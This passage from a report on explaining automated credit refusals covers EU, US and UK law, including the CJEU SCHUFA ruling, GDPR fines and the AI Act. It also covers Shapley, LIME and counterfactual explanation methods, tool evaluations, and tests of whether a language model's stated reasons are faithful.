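- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
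- the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted the firm to list scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires, and whether a trade secret can block it.

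The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) confers "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in the person's own case. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. A firm cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated.

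The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can compute even for a model whose workings it can't inspect directly. In the earlier car-loan example, the credit union would say that it used the share of card limits in use, missed payments and years in the job. It would add that without the missed payment, its estimate of the applicant's risk would have been 7%, below the 10% cut-off, instead of 14%.

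This explanation gives more numbers than Regulation B requires, but it doesn't identify the factors that weighed most. A lender active in both markets therefore can't assume that one standard letter will satisfy both laws.

An explanation simple enough to understand is hard for the applicant to check, and CK had good grounds for wanting to check hers. The expert's list would have let her recalculate the score, but it would also have revealed the formula and possibly other people's data. The CJEU left much of the checking to the authorities. If a firm believes that a full answer would expose a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at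 stake.

This right is strong on paper, but CK was still arguing over a €10 phone contract more than five years after her first court victory, and few rejected borrowers will pursue a claim for that long. The ruling may help borrowers more by changing the contracts that lenders sign with vendors. A vendor can no longer refuse to explain a score simply by claiming a trade secret, so a small lender has good reason to ask for a plain-language explanation with every score and a promise that the vendor will disclose its method to a regulator if necessary. A ten-person lender has little bargaining power against a national credit bureau, but if the bureau's score decides the application, the lender can at least point out that the bureau already owes the applicant an explanation.

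### Two fines for unexplained card refusals

German regulators have fined two financial companies for failing to explain automated rejections of credit card applications. The Berlin data protection commissioner fined one of them €300,000 in May 2023. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the company as Deutsche Kreditbank. Its system had rejected a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and the bank refused to give comprehensible reasons when the customer asked for them, according to the commissioner (BlnBDI, 2024). The decision cited Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, as well as the general duty to process data transparently.

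The Hamburg fine was larger, at €492,000. The city's data protection commissioner reported in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that an unnamed financial company had automatically refused cards to several customers despite their good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company's answers did not meet its legal duties. The company accepted the fine, which would have been higher without its full cooperation and hard work to improve its process.

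Both regulators objected to what the companies told customers after refusing them. A lender with a sound model could make the same mistake if nobody on its staff can answer a customer who asks for the reasons. The Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the decisive reasons in understandable terms. This requirement is close to the American idea of principal reasons, and is probably a good guide to what a European regulator will look for first.

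These sums are a poor guide to what a small lender would pay, because GDPR fines must be proportionate and regulators take a company's turnover into account.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

For consumer loans, the newer Directive 2023/2225 removes much of the difference between a refusal by software and a refusal by a loan officer using a score. The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later products. Its right to an explanation applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. It omits the GDPR's word "solely", so the applicant with 552 points would qualify.

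The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and, if the assessment relied on automated processing, disclose that too.

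All of these duties fall on the lender. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a small lender could send an applicant to the bureau for an explanation of the score, but the directive requires the lender itself to explain the whole assessment, which may consist mostly of a bought score. The lender must also have somebody available to reconsider the case.

Under the directive, lenders must comply from November 20, 2026, but a directive binds private lenders only through national law, which member states had to adopt by November 2025. France adopted its law in September 2025 and kept the 2026 start date. Where a country is late, a rejected applicant generally can't enforce the directive against a private lender and has to rely on the GDPR until the national law takes effect. A lender that operates in several countries may therefore face different start dates.

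### What the AI Act asks of the maker and the lender

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, points out that systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons are classed as high-risk. That class excludes systems that detect financial fraud and those that score only companies. Boosted trees clearly count as AI under the act. An ordinary scorecard may not, because the act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods.

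The act places most of the duties on the system's maker, which it calls the provider. The provider must manage the system's risks, train the system on suitable data, check those data for bias, and document how the system works. It must also design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight, and confirm that the system meets the requirements before selling it. The provider's duty to supply instructions is probably the most useful one for a lender using a vendor's model, because the instructions must contain enough information for the lender to interpret the system's output and use it properly.

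The lender, as the "deployer", has a shorter list:

- It must follow the maker's instructions and make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative.
- It must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.
- It must monitor the system, report serious problems and keep the logs for at least six months. Banks can meet much of this through the governance and records that financial law already demands.
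- It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

A lender also becomes a maker if it builds its own model, or if it puts its own name on or substantially modifies one it bought. A young online lender with an in-house model would have both sets of duties, and a credit union could take on both unintentionally by having a vendor's model rebuilt around its own loan data.

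Lenders that use AI to score individuals must assess its impact on fundamental rights, though most private companies that use high-risk AI don't have to. Before first using the system, the lender must describe how it will use it, how often and for how long, which groups of people it is likely to affect and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the supervisory authority of the results. A small lender can build on the data protection assessment it has already done and, in similar cases, on an assessment by the system's maker. The EU's AI Office has to provide a template.

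The act lets small and medium-sized makers of AI systems use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this option to somewhat larger firms called "small mid-caps". *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a note from the law firm Orrick, describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

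Fines are also lower for smaller firms. A large firm faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching most of the duties above. For small firms and mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a lender with €10 million in turnover would pay at most €300,000.

The simplified form helps firms that make models. A small lender that buys a model is subject to the lower fines, but it has the same duties as a large bank to do an impact assessment and assign trained people to oversee the model.

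### The delay to December 2027, and whether Article 86 moved

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, delayed these duties for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The delay applies to the maker's duties, the lender's duties and the impact assessment.

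Many high-risk systems will remain exempt even after the new date, because the AI Act applies to those already on the market or in use before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that one unit lawfully on the market before that date is enough for later units of the same type and model to qualify. A lender that signs up in 2028 for a scoring model on sale since 2026 could therefore be exempt from these duties, as long as the vendor has not significantly changed the design.

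Before the final vote, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole", as Soares reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026). He warned that it gives companies a reason to rush their riskiest systems to market. Vendors tend to retrain credit models as the economy and the borrowers change. But retraining that only updates the weights may not count as a change of design, and whether it does could decide if the act applies to most credit scores.

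Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when a human makes the decision. If a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

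Article 86 formally kept its original start date. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general start date remained August 2, 2026. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since then.

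A rejected applicant would still struggle to use this right today. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in the postponed part of the act, so a lender can argue that no high-risk credit system legally exists yet. The rule on older systems is a bigger obstacle, because any system in use in December 2026 was in service before December 2027 and so seems to fall outside the act unless its design later changes significantly. A court might read the article more generously, but a lender is unlikely to face many successful claims under the article before the end of 2027.

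Opinions differ on how much Article 86 will add once it applies. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have a limited effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

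Article 86 of the AI Act seems to add little for ordinary consumer loans, especially now that the Consumer Credit Directive covers decisions in which a person took part. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It could matter more to a sole trader who wants a business loan. The directive doesn't protect business borrowers, and the GDPR right is doubtful if a loan officer made the final decision. Article 86 would still cover the sole trader, who is a natural person whose creditworthiness the system evaluated.

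### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A UK lender can now let software decide alone on nearly any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, whereas an EU lender needs one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain in the UK for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

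As safeguards, the lender must still give applicants information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Applicants also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. For a small UK lender with an online application form, the change mostly removes the argument over whether it may automate decisions at all, but the lender still needs a way to explain a refusal and someone able to overturn it.

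The new articles apply if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. An officer who glances at a score and approves the refusal probably isn't meaningfully involved, but one who reads the bank statements and sometimes disagrees with the score probably is, and the applicant then loses these safeguards. UK applicants have no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive's wider right. But if a lender refuses because of information from a credit bureau, UK consumer credit law requires it to say so and identify the bureau, much as FCRA does in the United States.

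The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings came after Brexit, so UK courts may take them into account but aren't bound by them. This leaves it unclear whether a UK credit bureau is itself making a decision when a lender relies heavily on its score. If it isn't, an applicant rejected because of a bought score could face the gap that worried the CJEU, where the lender can't explain the score and the bureau doesn't have to. A UK lender that also offers loans to people in Ireland or elsewhere in the EU must follow EU rules for those customers.

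## Methods for explaining a complex model's decision, and how far to trust them

A lender that scores applicants with hundreds of decision trees still has to find out which factors counted most against someone it refused. It usually uses a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the model has produced its output. Shapley values, the most widely used method, divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the factors. A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one for people similar to the applicant. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to approval.

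All of these methods can work by running altered applicant data through the model and recording its predictions. A lender can therefore use them on a vendor's secret model, if the vendor allows enough test runs.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a joint venture among its partners. Applied to a credit model, his method divides an applicant's extra risk among the factors in the model.

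Suppose a model gives a reference applicant, who has low card utilisation and a long credit history, a 5% risk of default. High utilisation alone would raise the prediction to 9%, and a short history alone would raise it to 6%. The refused applicant has both, and the model predicts 20%. To divide the 15 extra points, turn the reference applicant into the refused one step by step, in each possible order:

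| Order of the changes | Points added by utilisation | Points added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, then history | 4 | 11 |
| History, then utilisation | 14 | 1 |
| Average | 9 | 6 |

Utilisation gets 9 points and the short history gets 6. Alone, utilisation would add 4 points and the short history would add 1. The other 10 points appear only when an applicant has both, and the method splits them equally.

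With J factors, the Shapley value of factor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (J − |S| − 1)! / J! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the prediction when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. With two factors, it is always one half.

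Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every set of factors, so two factors need four predictions and 30 need more than a billion. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), free software that dates from 2017, can avoid this for any kind of model by evaluating only a sample of the sets and fitting a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. A set of d factors out of m gets a weight proportional to 1 / [C(m, d) × d × (m − d)], where C(m, d) is the number of sets of that size. Sets with very few or nearly all of the factors therefore count most. For boosted trees, SHAP also has a faster algorithm that uses the structure of the trees.

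A lender can also reduce the computation by treating related factors as one. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) sort a credit record into six groups, so each comparison with a reference applicant takes 64 predictions. Comparing a refused applicant with 50 reference applicants takes 3,200 predictions, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

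Grouping related features also avoids scoring some impossible applicants. Suppose the refused applicant owes $8,000 on a $10,000 limit and the reference applicant owes $1,000 on a $5,000 limit. If the method changes only the limit to the reference value, the model has to score someone who owes $8,000 on a $5,000 limit but whose utilisation is still listed as 80%. Nobody like that was in the training data, so the prediction may be meaningless. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore swap the limit, balance and utilisation together. Unrealistic combinations of values from different groups can still occur.

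### The reference group decides the reasons

The factors in a scorecard do not interact, so changing factor j from the reference value rⱼ to the applicant's value xⱼ always changes z, the log-odds of default, by bⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ). This amount is the factor's Shapley value, because it is the same whichever order the factors are changed in. If the lender averages over a reference group, the Shapley value is bⱼ times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average.

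On a points scale, the method subtracts the group's average points from the applicant's points for each factor, as in the comments to Regulation B. For the four-factor scorecard discussed earlier, Shapley values would give one pair of reasons if the reference group is people who barely passed and a different pair if it is all applicants. The formula doesn't determine which group to use.

The choice of reference group matters for boosted trees too. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records, trained boosted trees on them and set a cut-off that declined the riskiest 20%. In each run, they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they chose the people most similar to the applicant instead of a random selection, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. When they explained the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, instead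 of the trained model, it changed for 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference group affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

One applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large, used 53% of a $30,809 card limit and had an account more than 90 days past due. Compared with random people who had just passed, the applicant's main problem was delinquency, which contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in log-odds. (A contribution can exceed the gap because other factors offset it.) The similar people had all missed payments too, but used only 27% of their limits on average. In the comparison with them, card debt contributed 1.14 and delinquency only 0.61.

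In the random comparison, the length of the credit history also counted against this applicant, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. This correctly reflected the model, because the simulation was designed to make a short history less risky for people with high utilisation. But a notice listing two reasons would have included this one, which would have baffled the applicant.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. They examine a procedure for writing notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. It allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with an applicant who was better than 75% of people on every factor. The advice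 is sensible but still leaves lenders a choice of reference, because both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups were close to the cut-off. A lender should probably choose its reference group in advance and record why, so that it cannot pick whichever group yields the most convenient reasons.

### From contributions to the sentences of a notice

A notice cannot print log-odds. The lender ranks the contributions, keeps the largest and matches each to a sentence. Here is an invented example for an applicant refused by a model with eight factors:

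| Factor in the model | Contribution to log-odds of default | Wording in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in two years | +0.40 | Missed payments |
| Inquiries in six months | +0.25 | Number of recent inquiries |
| Time in current job | +0.22 | Length of employment |
| Age of oldest account | +0.20 | Length of credit history |
| Card balance last month | +0.18 | Card balances |
| Average card balance over three months | +0.16 | Card balances |
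| Highest card balance in a year | +0.14 | Card balances |
| Income | −0.30 | None |

If the lender ranks the factors one by one, the notice lists the first four rows. If it adds the three balance factors together, card balances come first with 0.48 and length of credit history is no longer listed, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

The lender also has to ignore factors that helped the applicant. If it ranked contributions by size regardless of sign, income would come second, and the notice would list it as a reason for the refusal even though it counted in the applicant's favour. One of the companies in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an evaluation of commercial tools by Blattner and Spiess (2023), ranked factors this way.

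Sudjianto and Burakov warn that standard SHAP values for individual factors cannot, in general, be added up to get the value for a group. Suppose a model adds 6 points of risk only when an applicant has a high balance, high utilisation and a recent missed payment. If each factor is valued separately, each gets 2 points, so card debt (balance plus utilisation) gets 4 in total. If the method treats card debt as a single factor, card debt and the missed payment get 3 each. A grouped reason is also vaguer, since "card balances" could mean that the balance was too high or that the limit was too low.

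Software often matches the model's factors to sentences, but the lender decides which sentences are available and which factors go under each. Lenders did this with logistic regressions too, but a complex model may have hundreds or thousands of factors to fit into four sentences, so more information is lost.

### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known local surrogate method, dates from 2016. It works as follows:

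1. It generates a large number of made-up applicants by randomly varying the real applicant's data.
2. It records the complex model's prediction for each of them.
3. It gives more weight to those who resemble the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few factors, to the weighted predictions.
5. It reports the factors with the largest effects in the simple model.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

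Σ π(x′) [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, x′ is a made-up applicant, π is the weight for resemblance, and Ω is a penalty for complexity in g.

LIME's explanation depends on the range of made-up applicants to which it gives significant weight. Suppose a tree model predicts a 14% risk for anyone using more than half of their card limits and 8% for everyone else, and the applicant uses 80%. If the made-up applicants with significant weight all use between 70% and 90%, the model predicts 14% for all of them, so the fitted line is flat and LIME leaves utilisation out. If they range from 20% to 100%, the line slopes upward and utilisation may become the leading reason. Both lines describe the model correctly over their own range, so the lender has to choose the range. Because the made-up applicants are random, a second run may also give a slightly different answer.

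### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the solution to an optimisation problem: find the altered applicant x′ that minimises

cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ t and x′ ∈ A

where x is the real applicant, t is the cut-off and A is the set of changes that are possible in real life. The cost might be the number of factors that change, or the total size of the changes after putting them on a common scale.

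The refused car-loan applicant's z has to fall by about 0.4 to bring the risk from 14% to just under the 10% cut-off. Reducing utilisation from 60% to 40% would be just enough, as would four more years in the same job. After one more year in the job, the applicant would need to reduce utilisation only to 45%. Erasing the missed payment would be more than enough, but that is impossible, so the set A excludes it.

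The cost function determines which of these answers the applicant receives. The method recommends waiting a year if the function gives the wait a low weight, and paying off card debt if the weight is high. The applicant's actions can also have effects that the model doesn't capture. For example, paying off the cards with a personal loan improves one factor and may worsen another.

Counterfactual explanations may satisfy the EU Court of Justice, but they fit US law less well. The missed payment may well have been a principal reason for refusing the car loan, and a US notice has to include it even though the applicant cannot change it.

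### How commercial tools performed on lending models

Blattner and Spiess ran their evaluation with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre. They trained models on real credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. These models included a logistic regression that used relatively few factors and two complex models, boosted trees and a neural network, that used hundreds. They then asked technology companies for the four factors that counted most against each of 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted default risk exceeded 10%. Five companies took part, and the researchers added four open-source tools.

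Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. In the neighbour test, they found another applicant who was nearly identical on the four factors given as reasons and checked whether the model would refuse that person too. If it would not, something besides those factors must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they improved the applicant's values on the four factors and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen factors for comparison.

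| How the tool chose four factors | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 points | +1 point |

For the complex models, SHAP picked factors that clearly mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. Improving the factors LIME picked even raised the predicted risk slightly, on average. The tools that ranked SHAP values regardless of sign also did worse, with up to 24% of neighbours approved. The choice of method mattered a great deal, but the open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

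For the complex models, improving all four factors that SHAP identified brought only 13% of the refused applicants under the cut-off. This could mean that even the good tools missed some of the reasons for refusal, but Blattner and Spiess argue that the perturbation test is harsh. It changes four factors out of hundreds and leaves correlated factors untouched, whereas someone who pays off a credit card usually improves several at once. Many of the 3,000 applicants were also far from approval. The SHAP tools did very well on the neighbour test, which allows for correlation.

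The evaluation supports only the claim that good tools pick factors that matter more than random ones, and more than the factors most closely correlated with those picked. It cannot show that these were the four most important factors, and the researchers did not test how lenders turn factors into sentences. The tools may also have changed in the three years since. But a lender could run both tests on its own refusals, and this would be a reasonable way to validate the reasons it gives, even though the CFPB's circular has been withdrawn.

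The companies did much worse when the researchers asked them for a realistic path to approval within 12 months. For the logistic regression, the proposed changes got 80% of applicants approved, with an average of eight changes each. For the boosted trees, they got 36% approved with an average of 62 changes, and for the neural network, 27% with 137. One tool reached 98% on the boosted trees by proposing 235 changes per applicant. A quarter of the tools' proposed changes for the boosted trees were larger than any one-year change in the data.

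For about a third of the applicants, the path to approval involved none of the factors the same company had given as reasons for the refusal. An applicant who uses the notice as a guide to getting approved may therefore work on the wrong things. Defenders can fairly answer that Regulation B does not require notices to provide such a guide.

### What makes a reason "principal" when factors interact

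For the logistic regression in the evaluation, LIME did worse than SHAP on the neighbour test but better on the perturbation test. This can happen because the neighbour test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce a refusal, while the perturbation test checks whether the refusal depends on them.

The earlier example with utilisation and a short history shows how much these measures can disagree. Suppose the notice gives high utilisation as the only reason. Without it, the predicted risk would fall from 20% to 6%, so the reason looks excellent. But high utilisation alone produces a risk of only 9%, below a 10% cut-off, so the reason also looks incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three common measures of fidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that a lender has to justify its choice of measure by the purpose of the notice.

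Their main example is a serious objection to using Shapley values for notices. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had reported utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

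An alternative is to rank each factor by how much the risk would fall if only that factor changed. This rule fails when a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the rule attributes none of it to either factor, although together they may have caused the refusal. Defenders of Shapley values can also argue that splitting a joint effect avoids counting it twice, whereas the alternative rule would assign the full 4 to both the short history and the utilisation.

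Regulation B doesn't settle this, because both methods in its comments compare points on a scorecard, where factors do not interact. The lender could treat the interacting pair as one factor, which would then rank first with a contribution of 4. But the lender would have to decide which interactions are strong enough to combine in this way.

### When methods, tools and retrained models disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had met conflicting explanations in their everyday work. Blattner and Spiess also found conflicting explanations with credit data. For the complex models, two tools that both used the largest positive SHAP values agreed on average on only 1.8 of the four factors for the same applicant, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. For the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for the SHAP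 tools and 1.1 for the LIME tools.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. If one tool names the average card balance and another names the latest one, the applicant's notice would read the same either way. When the researchers sorted the factors into 14 broad categories, agreement between the SHAP tools on the complex models rose to 2.25 out of four reasons, so nearly two still depended on which tool the lender used. Shapley values and counterfactual explanations can also be expected to disagree often, because they answer different questions.

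*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. This could reduce confusion, but methods that agree can still share the same mistake. A lender can also manipulate explanations, for example by designing a model so that an innocuous factor appears to matter most.

Retraining a model can change its explanations even when the lender keeps the same explanation tool. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. If a lender trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings of this kind in 68%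 of them.

Researchers have proved that when two factors carry nearly the same information, no method can rank one above the other both accurately and consistently across equally good models. Some of those models rely more on one factor and some on the other, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about some of them unless it declares a tie. The researchers recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models, which reduced reversals in the ranking to below 1% but leaves interchangeable factors tied.

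This result worries lenders because reasons that change whenever they update a model look arbitrary. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) treats such changes as a compliance risk. But the theorem concerns the overall ranking of factors in a model, not the reasons for one person's refusal. The law also requires the reasons to match the model the lender used, so if the old model relied on income and the new one relies on the debt ratio, their notices can differ and both be true.

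For the same reason, averaging over 25 models is a poor solution for a notice if only one of them made the decision. It would work if the lender also based the decision on the average of the 25 predictions. Grouping the two factors into one reason about income and debts is simpler but less specific.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves another limit on what anyone can infer from a Shapley value. The theorem covers methods, including Shapley values, that are complete (the contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline) and linear (the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions). It shows that two models can behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still give a feature the same contribution.

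Suppose two models use only card utilisation. Both predict an 8% risk at the reference level of 30% and a 14% risk at the applicant's 60%, so utilisation has a Shapley value of 6 percentage points in both. In the first model, the risk falls steadily as the applicant pays down debt. In the second, it rises to 16% at 50% utilisation before it falls. Reducing utilisation by ten points would therefore lower the applicant's predicted risk under the first model but raise it under the second, even though the Shapley value is the same.

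The theorem is a good reason not to base advice on Shapley values. It is a weaker objection to using them in notices, where the lender has to identify what made the applicant score worse than the reference group, because utilisation did so in both models. A lender can also prevent this problem by constraining the model during training so that higher utilisation never lowers the predicted risk.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

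One purpose of giving reasons is to let applicants find mistakes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published an experiment on this, *Credit where credit is due*, in which Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five made-up credit applications. Participants had to imagine they were the applicant and decide whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision, and they earned money for correct answers.

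Two of the five decisions were correct. Another used wrong data, which listed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. The last two had faulty logic. The algorithm rejected one applicant earning £180,000 solely because of a debt collection account, and another earning £280,000 without considering income.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but left out how the algorithm used them. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. A third saw those factors with the sources and averages, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of correct answers and the difference from the baseline in percentage points.

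| | Available data (baseline) | Factors and importance | Factors with sources and averages | Same, plus decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relied on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged its decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make errors harder to see. It may also lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. The large drop in accuracy among people who saw the rule fits the second explanation.

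The results are less discouraging for lenders than they look. The list of factors and their importance, which is the explanation closest to a US notice, slightly improved people's ability to spot wrong data, the error that an applicant can most easily get a lender to fix. Whether a lender should reject a high earner over a debt collection account is partly a matter of policy, and the experiment's "correct" answer came from the researchers' own simplified model of missed payments.

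The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that explanations are worse than giving no explanation. It does give lenders a reason to test a notice by checking what readers do with it, because a survey asking participants whether they liked the explanations would have favoured the ones that made them less accurate.

### Can a language model's own reason count?

A lender that uses a large language model to recommend decisions could ask it for its reasons and get a fluent explanation, ready for the notice. The model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match whatever produced the recommendation. It might cite income because refusals often mention income, even if the deciding factor was a gap in the applicant's employment.

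*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests such explanations outside lending. When language models choose one candidate over another and explain the rejection, they tend to name something missing from the rejected candidate's profile. The experimenter added the missing fact to the profile and checked whether the choice changed. Adding it affected the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, and this result did not depend on any single model. Another comparison lost its statistical support when the experimenter left out one model, Mistral. So the stated reasons had some connection to the choices, but a lender cannot tell from an average effect over many choices whether the reason for a particular refusal is true.

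A lender could run the same test on its own applicants. Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant and gives an income of $2,900 a month as the reason. The lender changes the income in the file to $4,500 and runs the model 20 times. If the model still recommends refusal in 18 runs, income was probably not decisive. If it recommends approval in 17, income mattered, but a factor missing from the model's explanation may have mattered more. The lender therefore has to vary the other facts in the file too, including ones that should be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name and postcode.

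Even this test can reject a true reason. If low income and a recent bankruptcy would each have led to a refusal, changing either one alone doesn't change the decision. The lender has to change both together, as it would when computing Shapley values. By then it is explaining the model from the outside, and has used the model's own account only to choose which factors to test. Without such checks, a lender has no good basis for telling an applicant that the stated reason is the actual one.

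## Models simple enough to read, and what they cost in accuracy

A lender can avoid much of this checking by using an interpretable model, whose structure shows how each factor affects the result. The reasons for a refusal then come from the same calculation as the refusal. The usual objection is that such models rank applicants less accurately than boosted trees or neural networks. In tests on credit data, the difference ranges from zero to about five AUC points (one point is 0.01 AUC), depending largely on how much data the lender has and which interpretable model it tries.

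### What makes a model interpretable

A small or familiar model can still be hard to interpret. In a neural network with only 20 weights, for example, the effect of each factor still depends on the others. Researchers also use "interpretable" loosely. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) notes that they often conflate simplicity, transparency and simulatability (whether a person can work through the model by hand).

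To count as simple enough to read, a lending model should let anyone who has it and an applicant's file calculate how much each factor, or small group of factors, added to the score, without a separate explanation method. It should also let them check that each factor's effect makes sense across its whole range.

A scorecard with 80 correlated inputs can pass the first part and fail the second. Suppose two of the inputs are last month's card utilisation and the three-month average. The two nearly always move together, so training may give them weights of +3 and −1, which fit past loans about as well as +1 and +1. Compared with people at 50% on both measures, an applicant who used 60% of their card limits last month but averaged 40% has 0.3 added to their log-odds of default by last month's figure. Their lower average adds another 0.1 because its weight is negative. A notice that listed "average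 card utilisation" as a reason would describe the model accurately but make no sense to the applicant.

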